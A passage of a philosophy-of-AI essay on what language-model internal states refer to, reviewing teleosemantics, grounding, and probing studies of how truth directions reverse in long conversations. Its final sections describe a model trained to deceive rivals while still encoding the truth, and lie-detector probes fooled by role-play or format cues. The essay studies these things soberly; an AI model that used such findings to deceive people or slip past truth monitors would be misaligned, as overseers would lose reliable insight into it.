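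This principle can account for a single state that serves many words and languages. Mentions of "Parigi", "the French capital" and "Paris" all count towards the French city because the writers were referring to it. The principle also explains why a feature that marks full stops has no referent, since writers don't use full stops to refer to anything. It allows for deference too, because a sentence about elms counts towards elms even if its writer couldn't have recognised one. If the model has only one state for elms and beeches, and text about each contributed equally to it, the state doesn't refer to either kind of tree in particular.

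A bridging principle still has to specify which state it applies to, including the layer, the tokens and how active the state must be, because a tool can split or merge features. It also has to define a mention's contribution, perhaps as how much the state would differ if the developer had trained the model without that mention. Measuring this exactly would require retraining the model for each mention, so researchers would have to estimate it. Finally, the principle has to explain why the relevant source is Paris and not the sentences about Paris, which are a closer cause of the state. The formula assumes that the source is Paris, because it counts mentions by what their writers referred to. A defender needs an independent reason for this assumption and might find one in the job the state does in the model, which is the subject of the functional account.

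### What would change the referent

The causal-historical account predicts that what a word refers to doesn't depend on the model's beliefs. A user who persuades a model that Paris is a colony on Mars has given it a false belief about the French city. Similarly, as in Kripke's example of Gödel and the fictional Schmidt, a model can credit the wrong person with a discovery and still be writing about the person it names. Old and new versions of a model can also contradict each other about Paris, and associate different things with it, while still writing about the same city, provided both learned "Paris" from the practice of using the name for the French city.

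The referent should survive internal changes as well. Cappelen and Dever ask whether a program trained in Oslo to recognise ducks is still about ducks after someone emails it to a computer in Austin. It would be strange if it weren't, since the copy owes its settings to the same training. They find other examples harder, such as a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its own categories as it receives new cases. After some years, it disagrees with many of its original labels. It might have become better at detecting cancer, or it might have started to track a different disease or some pattern in blood chemistry of no medical interest. Its history starts from cancer in all three scenarios. Kripke's simple picture doesn't specify which changes preserve reference, so it can't settle whether the detector's output is still about cancer.

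A word's referent should change when the practice of using the word changes. Green describes how this happened to the meaning of "beg the question", which used to mean only assuming a premise that is in dispute. Once enough people had used it to mean "raise the question", it meant that as well. One person's misuse couldn't have had this effect. Similarly, one user's odd use of "Paris" shouldn't change what the name refers to in everyone else's conversations. Because a model's weights usually stay fixed after release, it may keep using words in the older way after people have changed how they use them.

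Predictions about what an internal state refers to depend on the bridging principle. Suppose a developer trains the model from the earlier example on 200,000 new mentions of Paris, Texas, and each contributes to the same state as strongly as each old mention did. The French city's share falls from 0.9 to 0.3, and the Texan town's share rises to 0.7. Under the principle adapted from Evans, the state's referent has probably changed, as the referent of "Madagascar" did. Under a principle closer to Kripke's picture, the state might still refer to the French city, because its chain began there, and the model would now be confusing the two places. For names in human speech, the two principles give different answers only in unusual cases like "Madagascar", but they could often do so for a model that developers retrain regularly.

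Researchers also couldn't confirm either version by looking only inside the model. Suppose a developer on Twin Earth trains a model on text that matches ours character for character, with the same starting weights and the same order of training. The two models end up with identical weights, so they compute identical activations for every input. On the causal-historical account, their words for water still refer to different liquids, and if internal states inherit reference from words, so do their internal concepts. No probe or steering experiment could reveal the difference. Researchers would have to find out where the training text came from and what its writers were talking about.

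## The functional account: what training selected a state to track

On the *functional account* of reference, also called *teleosemantics*, an internal state is about whatever it carries information about, provided that evolution or learning selected it for carrying that information. The philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan developed versions of this account in the 1980s, mainly for states of living things. The functional account starts from internal states, so it doesn't need the extra principle that the causal-historical account needs to get from words to the states inside a model. It might also explain how a state formed by training on sentences about Paris could be about the city instead of the sentences.

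### Why information alone is too weak

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree with Yetman that carrying information isn't enough to make a state a representation, because every effect carries information about its cause, as smoke does about fire. Information alone also can't explain how a state could misrepresent something, a difficulty that Jerry Fodor made famous as the *disjunction problem*.

Suppose researchers have labelled one of a model's states "Paris, France", and they count how often it is active in 100,000 sentences that mention a place. These are invented numbers:

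| What the sentence is about | Sentences | Active on | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The French city | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |
| The Texan town, with a clue such as "Dallas" | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| The Texan town, with no such clue | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| Other places | 89,000 | 89 | 0.1% |

If a state is about whatever it carries the most information about, no state can ever be wrong. The natural reading here is that the state stands for the French city and is mistaken on the 450 Texan sentences without a clue. But its activity carries about 0.39 bits of information about whether a sentence concerns the French city, and about 0.43 bits about whether it concerns *either the French city or the Texan town with no clue*, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. By this mutual information test, the state is about the either-or category, and all 450 activations are correct. We could keep adding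 exceptions in the same way until any state was about exactly the things that activate it.

### How selection makes room for mistakes

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Only the pumping helped past animals survive, so it explains why hearts exist today. On the leading view in the philosophy of biology, that makes pumping the heart's function.

The same reasoning applies to neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Their function is to detect edges because evolution selected them for doing so. In an illusion called Kanizsa's triangle, people see the outline of a triangle that isn't drawn. Some of these neurons are active even though there is no edge, so they fail to perform their function. On the functional account, such a failure is a *misrepresentation*.

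Training also selects, because it strengthens whatever lowers the model's prediction error, or loss. Suppose the state in the table lowers the loss by 0.2 each time it is active on a French sentence and raises it by 0.3 each time it is active on a Texan one. The loss rises on Texan sentences because the state makes "Louvre" more probable where the text goes on to mention the county courthouse. The total reduction is $9{,}500 \times 0.2 = 1{,}900$ and the total increase is $475 \times 0.3 = 142.5$. Training keeps the state because it helps on the French sentences, despite the errors it causes on the Texan ones. The state therefore has the function of tracking the French city, and its activity on Texan sentences is misrepresentation.

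A state can track something without being right most of the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that if missing a predator is fatal, it makes sense for an animal's alarm to err on the side of caution. Even if nine alarms in ten are false, the animal has the alarm because it sometimes detects a real predator.

An account of stable reference has to allow for error. Otherwise it couldn't distinguish a state that has gone wrong about Paris from a state that is now about something else. Harding includes the possibility of error in the definition of representation. Yetman leaves it out on the grounds that accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure, which is a reasonable point about explaining behaviour. For example, a map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly is as good as a perfect map for a driver who stays on the highways.

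Fodor doubted that selection solves the whole problem. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, and in its pond nearly all of these are flies. Evolution would have favoured the same frogs whether we describe their target as flies or as small dark moving things. So selection can distinguish the French city from the Texan town, because responding to one helped and responding to the other hurt, but it has more trouble distinguishing properties that always occurred together.

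### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière use the functional account to answer what they call the *vector grounding problem*, which is the problem of explaining how the lists of numbers, or *vectors*, in a language model could be about something like Paris unless someone interprets them that way. It descends from a problem that Stevan Harnad raised in 1990 for older AI programs, which computed with symbols. Someone trying to learn Chinese from only a dictionary written in Chinese would apparently never get from the characters to the things they stand for, because every entry leads only to more characters. Going from numbers to more numbers seems no better.

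Researchers use the word "grounding" for at least five different relations, which Coelho Mollo and Millière separate. The examples here adapt theirs to Paris.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and a thing in the world | A state and the city of Paris |
| Sensorimotor | A word and stored perceptions or movements | "Paris" and an image of the Eiffel Tower |
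| Relational | A word and other words | "Paris" with "capital" and "France" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' uses of a word | "Paris, Texas?" "No, the one in France." |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | "Paris" and its entry in a database |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. A stored image of the Eiffel Tower is another internal state, so we can still ask what makes it about the tower. The same question applies to related words, database entries and other speakers' meanings, because each connects one representation with another. The two allow an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of the inferences they permit.

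For referential grounding, a state must carry information about a thing and have a history that gave it the function of doing so. Coelho Mollo and Millière think models easily meet the first condition, even though models get their information about a city like Paris from what people have written. Most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any and also rely on other people's words. The second condition is harder to meet because initial training only compares predicted tokens with actual ones, so it isn't obvious why any state would have the function of tracking a city.

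### What next-word prediction selects for

A model's immediate task in initial training is to predict the next token, but it may perform other tasks to do so. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on prediction can favour states that track things in the world, because such states help the model predict many different texts efficiently.

Suppose texts mention 200 cities, introduce each in 50 ways, and then state any of 20 facts about it. A model that stored every pairing of an introduction with a fact would need $200 \times 50 \times 20 = 200{,}000$ links. A model with one state per city would need $200 \times 50 = 10{,}000$ links from introductions to states and $200 \times 20 = 4{,}000$ from states to facts, for a total of 14,000. A model has limited room in its weights, so training favours one state per city, which takes fewer links.

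Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its activations that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Memorised games can't easily explain the model's skill, because Yetman reports that a version trained without a quarter of the game's possible lines of play still chose legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time.

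Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have the function of tracking the board. However, the moves so far fully determine the board position, so a state that tracks the board also tracks a property of the list of moves. They acknowledge that Othello is an unusually favourable case, with fixed rules and a closed set of pieces and squares. For models trained on ordinary text, they expect such functions only in limited areas.

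### What tuning on human feedback adds

Their stronger argument concerns the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In *preference tuning*, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred answers more probable. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a case in which these people consider only factual accuracy.

Suppose so many novels describe Paris hotel rooms with a view of the Eiffel Tower that a model predicts this view for any hotel in the city. Someone asks whether all hotels in Paris have it, and the model produces two answers, one yes and one no. Judges who know the city prefer the no. Tuning on their preferences then strengthens states that help the model's answers match the real city, even where they differ from what novelists usually write.

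On this argument, success now depends on the world as well as the text. Other common criteria for good answers, such as helpfulness, have a similar effect, since travel advice helps only if the train it recommends exists. A model that still makes things up can have states about Paris, because what a state is about depends on its function, not on how often it performs that function well.

Grindrod objects that models were already impressive before tuning, so tuning contributes too little to their abilities to be what gives their states meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and meaning are separate matters, since simple organisms have states that are about things and a complex system could have none. The reply is convincing, but it leaves open how many states tuning affects. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim worldly functions only for areas in which tuning emphasised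 accuracy, and a developer's judges may never see an answer about Paris, for example.

The judges also pose a problem because they can reward only what they believe to be accurate. Suppose they prefer a false answer in 3 of 100 comparisons about Paris. Tuning then rewards agreement with the judges in all 100 comparisons and agreement with the facts in only 97, which suggests that the state's function is to track the judges' opinions. A defender could answer that developers use these judges because their opinions are usually right, so accuracy helps explain why the model is tuned this way. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves suggest that developers' design choices are part of the selection a model undergoes. But if so, what a state is about depends on developers' reasons for choosing a training method as well as on the method itself.

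### Cameras and bodies

According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, a model doesn't need a camera or a robot body to have states about the world, because tuning can give a text-only model such states. They also argue that adding images or a body isn't enough. The model CLIP learned to match images with captions, but they doubt that its states have the function of tracking the things in the pictures, because its training rewarded only correct matches. In the SayCan system, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a robot carries them out. Nobody retrains the language model if the robot drops a cup, so having a robot attached doesn't change what the model's states are about. Training on the results of physical actions can add new functions, as it plausibly did for the robot-control model RT-2.

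Their doubts about CLIP are hard to reconcile with their argument about text prediction. If tracking cities is an efficient way to predict text about cities, then tracking dogs should be an efficient way to match pictures of dogs with captions. It is unclear why only training on text prediction would give states the function of tracking things in the world.

### The city, the word or the kind of text?

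A state that tracks Paris could be about the city, the word "Paris", or a kind of text in which words such as "Louvre" and "Seine" are likely to come next. If the state is active on "the French capital" as well as on "Paris", and switching it on leads the model to facts about the city, it doesn't just track the word. The kind of text is harder to rule out because it occurred together with the city during training, just as small dark things occurred together with flies in the frog's environment.

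Dretske discussed a similar problem about bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the earth's magnetic field slopes downwards towards the north. Bacteria that follow it swim down, away from the oxygen near the surface, which would harm them. Does the magnet's alignment represent the direction of magnetic north or the direction of safe water?

Millikan answers by looking at what the rest of the bacterium needs from the magnet. Swimming where the magnet pointed helped past bacteria survive only if there was safe water in that direction, so on her view the alignment represents safe water. If someone moves a northern bacterium to the southern hemisphere, it swims up into oxygen-rich water. Its magnet is still aligned with the field but misrepresents where the safe water is.

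A model's later layers use the Paris state to make certain tokens more probable. During initial training, this helped whenever those tokens came next, even if the text was false of Paris, as when a novelist described an impossible view of the Eiffel Tower. Millikan's approach therefore seems to imply that the state is about a kind of text.

A defender of text-only training could answer that the city explains why those tokens came next, since writers mention the Louvre because it is in Paris. That explanation holds for most sentences, but all the successful predictions matched how the text continued, and only some of them also required a fact about the city.

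After preference tuning, the state helps only if the resulting answer is accurate about the city, at least on topics that the tuning covered. So the same state may be about a kind of text before tuning and about the city afterwards. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a similar consequence. They imagine a model that, by extraordinary luck, reaches the exact weights of a tuned model through initial training alone. Its states would lack whatever reference depended on tuning, even though its activations would be the same as the tuned model's.

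They don't try to settle every such choice. They treat theories of content as scientific explanations, and think it misguided to demand that these theories always assign a state one determinate content. That may be reasonable for explaining a model's behaviour. But anyone who claims that the state has kept its referent needs to know whether it is about the city or the text, since the facts can change while most writing stays the same, as in the example of Poland moving its capital.

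### Telling a content from the cue that triggers it

The same difficulty arises in research on whether models can report their own internal states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) suppose that steering makes a model's activations larger than usual, and that large activations directly make the model more likely to write "my activations were altered". Its reports could be reliable even if the state behind them tracked only the size of the activations and not tampering. They write that a state that "merely covaries" with another "is not thereby *about* it".

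They propose three kinds of evidence that a state has a particular content, all of which apply to Paris as well.

The state should be active in new cases that fit its content. A state for the city of Paris should be active on an unfamiliar description of the city or on its latitude and longitude, while a state for the word "Paris" should be active on "plaster of Paris".

Other parts of the model should use the state as information about that content. If the state stands for the city of Paris, it should affect answers about time zones and flight distances, not only the probability of words that often appear near "Paris".

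Finally, the state should follow the content when researchers separate it from the cue that usually triggers it. For the word and the city, this requires four kinds of sentence:

| | About the French city | Not about it |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "Paris" | "She flew to Paris to see the Louvre." | "Plaster of Paris sets in minutes." |
| Doesn't contain "Paris" | "The French capital has raised its bus fares." | "She flew to Rome to see the Forum." |

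A state that tracks Paris should be active on both sentences in the left column and on neither in the right. To test whether a state tracks Paris or a romantic style of writing, one could compare a report on drains in Paris with a love story set in the museums and cafés of Vienna.

Singh and colleagues ran a test of this kind on models' reports about steering. They extended an experiment by Jack Lindsey in which researchers told a model that they might inject a "thought" into its activations, then asked what it detected. In the added trials, they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a particular concept, without altering its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B seldom reported tampering on ordinary trials. They reported it more often after steering, but also on many of the obsession trials. When the models could choose a separate answer for manipulation by text, Llama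 performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models prompts containing a false claim, for example that Rome is the capital of France. From worked examples, the models had to predict which of three levels described how strongly their own activations favoured the true answer, Paris. Llama 3 70B was right 46 per cent of the time. A simple classifier that received only the input embeddings of the two names was right 49 per cent of the time, so a model could do this well without any access to its later activations. The same check is useful for an internal state that supposedly tracks Paris. If the input embeddings sort the test sentences as well as the state does, results on those sentences aren't evidence that the state tracks anything beyond the words.

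Singh and colleagues describe such evidence as stronger but still open to challenge. Evidence about a text-only model has a further limit, because researchers can present Paris to the model only through text about Paris. Current tests can rule out the word "Paris" and many kinds of text as what the state tracks. To go further, researchers need cases where the facts differ from what people usually write, like those Williams suggested for capitals, and they need to know whether training rewarded matching the facts or matching what people usually write.

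### Would a model do just as well without reference?

An untrained model's random starting weights could by chance match those of a finished chatbot exactly. Coelho Mollo and Millière call such a model *Swamp LLM*, after a thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and creates a perfect copy of a person. It would give the same answers as the chatbot, but on the functional account its states wouldn't be about anything, because nothing selected them. So whether a model's states refer to anything seems to make no difference to how well it performs, and good answers seem to be no evidence that they do.

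*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (Havlík, 2023) describes a related problem, which is that we have no clear criterion, independent of our own judgement, for telling a system that understands from one that only behaves as if it does. Some successes certainly require little understanding. In Havlík's example, a program draws "red circle on the sea" just by matching the words to one of 27 possible pictures, which combine three colours, three shapes and three backgrounds.

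Yetman responds by testing whether models succeed by looking up stored responses. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, so success on unfamiliar problems counts against a look-up table. In Patel and Pavlick's colour experiment, the model received 60 examples of colour codes with their names, then had to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34 per cent of the time. They then changed all the codes while preserving the relations between colours, so the new pairs were unlikely to have appeared in the training text. The model still scored 36 per cent, compared with 13 per cent when they shuffled the codes at random. This is good evidence that the model represents relations between colours. But Yetman leaves open whether such representations concern text or the world, so the result rules out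 only one way of succeeding without reference.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that Swamp LLM would perform as well as a trained model. On their view, reference doesn't improve a model's answers. A heart that formed by chance would pump as well as any other, but pumping wouldn't be its function. Likewise, if Swamp LLM wrote that Paris is in Germany, nothing in its history would make that a mistake. A trained model's history provides a standard for mistakes and also explains why the model has states that work at all.

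This reply is consistent, but it means that tests of a model's outputs and activations can never confirm reference by themselves. The functional account has an advantage over the debate about understanding because a model's training history doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the model. But developers often keep the details of that history private, which makes the account harder to apply in practice.

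### When a state gets a new function

On the functional account, training determines what an internal state is about, and unusual activation during later use is normally misrepresentation. A user who insists that Paris is a colony on Mars doesn't change the model's weights. If training gave the internal state the function of tracking the French city, it is still about that city, and a model that agrees with the user is wrong. The same is true if most of a chatbot's users live near Paris, Texas, and rarely mention Texas when they talk about it. The internal state might then be wrong most of the time it is active, like the predator alarm, but it would still be about the French city.

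Similarly, training could have selected Lampinen and colleagues' factuality direction for either of two functions, and whether the direction misrepresented the answers after the opposite-day exchange depends on which one it was.

Coelho Mollo and Millière complicate this prediction by suggesting that selection can also happen within a conversation. Examples in a prompt, such as Patel and Pavlick's colour codes, can set a new task and favour activation patterns that suit it. If this counts as selection, a state could acquire a function during a conversation. The weights would stay the same, though, so the function would presumably last only as long as the conversation.

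Further training is a more serious source of change. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that even a brief period of training would begin to give Swamp LLM's states functions, so retraining could also give an established state a new one. Suppose a developer trains a model on many documents about Lamar County, Texas, and the model comes to use a different state to predict text about Paris, France. The old state remains only because it helps predict text about Paris, Texas. If its function depends on what has recently kept it in place, it is now about the Texan town, but if its whole history counts equally, it may still be about the French city. Biology gives some support to the recent-history version, since penguins' wings are for swimming, although penguins' ancestors used them to fly.

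Retraining can also change the vehicle without changing the referent, provided that training selected both the old and new directions to track the French city. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to compare what the two directions do and find out what the additional training rewarded.

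## Testing stability over a conversation

Unlike retraining, a conversation doesn't change a model's weights, so if a direction comes to stand for something else during one, the cause must be the text in the context. Lampinen and colleagues looked for such changes. They took a direction that separated true answers from false ones in short exchanges, kept it fixed, and followed it through longer conversations. Their opposite-day result was a preliminary test.

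### Scoring a direction turn by turn

Most of the experiments used the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The researchers had a language model write yes-or-no questions and then rewrite each one to reverse the correct answer, so that "Yes" and "No" answers were balanced. They filtered the results by hand. *General* questions, about basic science or what kind of system the model is, should have the same answers in any conversation. *Topic* questions are about the subject of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences) for a conversation about machine consciousness.

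The researchers added each question to the conversation as the user's next message. As in the short exchanges, the probe scored both possible answers, including the one the model wouldn't have given.

Let $\phi(q,a)$ be the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$. The score is a log-odds, so a score of 2 means that the probe gives the answer a probability of about 0.88 of being right. If $a_i^+$ is the right answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ the wrong one, the *margin* is

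$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right].$$

Suppose a user and a model spend eight turns discussing chakras, which some spiritual traditions describe as energy centres in the body. The scores below are invented.

| Question | Right answer | Right / wrong score at the start | Difference | Right / wrong score after 8 turns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do chakras cause fevers? | No | 2.0 / −1.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 / 1.0 | −1.5 |
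| Are you a god? | No | 3.0 / −2.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 / 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Are you a computer program? | Yes | 2.5 / −1.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 0.5 |

The margin falls from 12.0 to −3.5. The right answer to the last question still scores higher, so a negative margin doesn't mean every pair of answers has switched places. Changing both answers' scores by the same amount doesn't affect the margin. If the conversation had lowered all six later scores by a further 2, the margin would still be −3.5. This is useful because the real conversation about consciousness both reversed the order of the answers and pushed them all somewhat towards the false side.

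### From opposite day to chakras

The opposite-day reversal happened gradually. True and false answers were less separate after the user announced the rule, and their order reversed over the next two answers, in which the model wrongly placed the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica and claimed that the Earth is larger than the sun. A direction that separated ethical answers from unethical ones reversed too.

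After refitting the probe with opposite-day examples, Lampinen and colleagues replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. One was a published exchange about a model's consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The margin for general questions held up fairly well in both conversations, but the margin for topic questions became negative. The effect appeared about a third of the way up the layers, where a probe could first detect factuality, and persisted through the later layers.

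The model's own answers changed in a similar pattern. These are the percentages it got right:

| Questions | No earlier conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The chakras conversation is the clearer test because scoring the consciousness questions requires treating "No" as the right answer to whether the model has experiences, and some philosophers would dispute that answer.

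The reversals occurred whether or not Gemma had written the replies. The researchers saw similar reversals when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side as close to the original as they could. They also replayed a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the scores swung back and forth depending on which side the model had just taken.

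A single exchange could undo part of the change. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added a message telling the model it was under evaluation and asking it to review its replies, followed by a reply criticising those earlier replies. The topic margin moved a long way back but didn't become positive. Unexpectedly, the general margin got worse, while accuracy on general questions stayed at 94.8 per cent.

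Stories that the model supplied at the user's request had much less effect. A story about a civilisation inside the sun changed the scores very little. One about a language model with Gemma's name becoming conscious changed them somewhat more, but far less than the conversations did. So reading false statements is not enough to produce the reversal. It seems to matter that they are asserted in the model's own turns.

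The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed the same changes more weakly, and the 4-billion-parameter one changed little, either because it is small or because it uses long contexts poorly. Qwen3 14B, from another developer, reversed in the opposite-day test. It couldn't be used in the longer tests because it got only 52.2 per cent of the consciousness questions right before any conversation.

For steering, the researchers used a different direction, fitted at the token before the answer to predict whether the answer would be "Yes". With no earlier conversation, pushing activations along this direction made "Yes" more likely on chakra questions. After the chakras conversation, the same push made "No" more likely. On the consciousness questions, the push had similar effects before and after.

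Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their results. They tested few properties and few conversations, since each conversation needs its own questions. Their probe reads activations after the answer is already in the text, so it can't show that the model uses this state to choose an answer. The steering experiment doesn't show this either, because it concerns a different token. Asking a question may itself change the role the model is playing, and nobody yet knows the mechanism behind the reversals.

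### Familiar words in a new arrangement

Context can rearrange the activations for ordinary words as well. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated a long list by stepping repeatedly from a word to one of its neighbours, and gave Llama 3.1 8B the list but not the grid. To continue the list correctly, the model has to produce a word that is next to the last one on the grid.

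As the list got longer, the average activations for the words came to form a grid themselves. The researchers measured this with the *Dirichlet energy*,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Low energy means that neighbouring words have similar activations. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly.

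The old associations didn't disappear. In a version with the words in a ring, "apple" and "orange" were still close together at layer 6. By layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching their positions in the ring. The usual order of the days of the week was harder to override. When the researchers put the days in a ring in scrambled order, the two most prominent dimensions of the activations still reflected the usual order, and the next two reflected the scrambled one. The model still learned to follow the scrambled ring.

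Park and colleagues connect their results with conceptual role semantics, and this is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing a theory of meaning. On that theory, "apple" has acquired a new role in the list and so, to some extent, a new meaning. But the new role may be limited. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models often can't use such representations flexibly, even when the activations match the hidden pattern well. A new arrangement in context also doesn't have to replace an old one. In *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues mixed steps from two different graphs and found both graphs in the activations, in perpendicular sets of directions.

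Why should the change be sudden? Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a model as weighing up hypotheses about its context. Suppose the hypotheses are that the next reply comes from an ordinary assistant or from a spiritual teacher, with starting odds of 99 to 1 for the assistant, and that each turn of the conversation is five times as probable if the speaker is the teacher. After $N$ turns, the odds for the teacher are

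$$\frac{P(\text{teacher})}{P(\text{assistant})} = \frac{1}{99}\times 5^N.$$

In this invented example, the probability of the teacher is about 5 per cent after one turn, 20 per cent after two, 56 per cent after three and 86 per cent after four. Each turn has equal weight, but the probability rises most in the third and fourth. Bigelow and colleagues report similar S-shaped curves in models' behaviour as the number of examples in the context grows.

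On their account, steering changes the starting odds, so the same push should always favour the same hypothesis. That is hard to reconcile with a push that makes "Yes" more likely before the chakras conversation and "No" more likely after it. But that push was along a direction for "Yes" rather than one for a kind of speaker, so the conflict isn't decisive.

### Changed views and fixed labels

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured what models say and do after long contexts, but did not examine their activations. They asked a model for its position, had it debate, read or do research, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7 per cent of its stated positions. It changed 72.7 per cent when the other model tried to persuade it by presenting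 relevant facts. Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its answers to political questions after reading long texts by political writers and figures.

The researchers then hid the sentences most relevant to each political question. After reading conservative text, Grok 4 had changed its answers in 90 per cent of cases on a smaller set of questions, and it still did so when the 200 most relevant sentences were hidden. The general slant of the text apparently mattered more than any information about the topic. This fits the idea that a long context affects which kind of speaker the model imitates.

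None of this shows a change of reference. If GPT-5 first supports a policy and later opposes it, we can say it changed its position only because both answers are about the same policy. Likewise, a model that denies being a god at the start of the chakras conversation and claims to be one at the end has contradicted itself only if "god" means the same thing both times.

Common tools are poorly suited to following such changes. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) argues that sparse autoencoders in effect assume that the concepts active at one token are independent of those active at earlier tokens. In real text, activations depend heavily on what came before, and the number of dimensions they need grows as the text goes on. Lubana and colleagues instead split each activation into a part predictable from the context and a part that is new at that token. An analyst who names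 a feature using short excerpts needs to test whether the name still fits forty messages into a conversation before relying on it there.

### Three explanations of a reversed direction

After the chakras conversation, false answers about chakras score higher than true ones along the refitted direction. There are at least three ways to explain this:

- The direction stood for truth at the start and has come to stand for something else.
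- It has stood for truth throughout, but the model now places false answers on the true side, either by mistake or because it is playing a character who would believe them.
- It never stood for truth. It stood for something that usually goes with truth in short factual exchanges, such as what the current speaker would accept.

The general questions are strong evidence against a simple change of referent. At the same point in the conversation, true answers about physics still score higher than false ones. If the direction now stood for falsehood, those scores should have reversed too. A single property, "what the current speaker would accept", can explain the scores at both the start and the end of the conversation. At the start, the speaker is an ordinary assistant, who would accept mostly true answers. By the end, the speaker is a spiritual teacher, who presumably agrees with everyone else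 about sound in space. We therefore don't need to suppose that the direction changed from standing for truth to standing for what a spiritual teacher would accept.

A change of vehicle is another possibility, in which the model still tracks truth but along a different direction. For one question, the probe's contribution to the margin is

$$v\cdot(a^+ - a^-) = \lVert v\rVert\,\lVert a^+ - a^-\rVert\cos\theta,$$

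where $v$ is the probe's direction, $a^+$ and $a^-$ are now the activations at the right and wrong answers, and $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and the difference between them. If context rotates that difference by less than 90 degrees from $v$, the margin shrinks but stays positive. It becomes negative only beyond 90 degrees. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, found that adding context does rotate truth directions, and that relevant text usually changes them more than random text. But for a rotation to explain the chakras result, it would have to be very large for topic questions and small for general ones.

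### Did the direction ever stand for truth?

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how easily a probe can appear to track truth without doing so. In the paper's game, the model receives a secret digit, 0 or 1, and should report it correctly to an ally but report the other digit to a rival. On ally trials, the true digit and the digit the model should report are always the same, so we can't tell which of the two a probe trained only on these trials tracks.

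He scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen case with digit 1 above one with digit 0, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is complete reversal. He trained Gemma 2 9B until it answered every rival falsely. The probe fitted to ally trials scored 0.006 on rival trials. A probe fitted to both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the digit, although the first probe's score had made it look as if the model had stopped representing the truth.

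But the prompt stated the digit, so the second probe may have found a stored copy of it. That probe also had about twice as many examples to learn from. In the model that always deceived rivals, steering along the probe's direction made at most 2 answers in 1,000 truthful. So the state carries the information, but there is little sign that the model uses it to answer. Yetman's proposal requires both for a state to count as a representation.

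Lampinen and colleagues fitted their first probe only to exchanges where the true answer was also the answer the context called for, so the game is a good explanation for the first opposite-day reversal. Refitting the probe with opposite-day examples rules out the possibility that it tracks the answer the context calls for, but it could still track what the current speaker would accept instead of what is true. The new examples don't separate these two because someone playing opposite day doesn't believe the answers they give, whereas a spiritual teacher presumably believes in chakras.

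von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested more of these rivals. They told three models to be characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected nearly 9,000 replies. To keep the instructions from giving away the answer, they placed both the character's false reply and the ordinary assistant's true one after the same instructions. Several existing probes then did much worse. One fell from 0.901 to 0.328 on Llama 3.3 70B, where 0.5 would again be guessing.

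Other tests showed that some of those probes were tracking whether an answer followed the requested format. In one, the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. Nearly all the existing probes rated "[11]", the wrong sum in the right brackets, as more truthful than "(13)".

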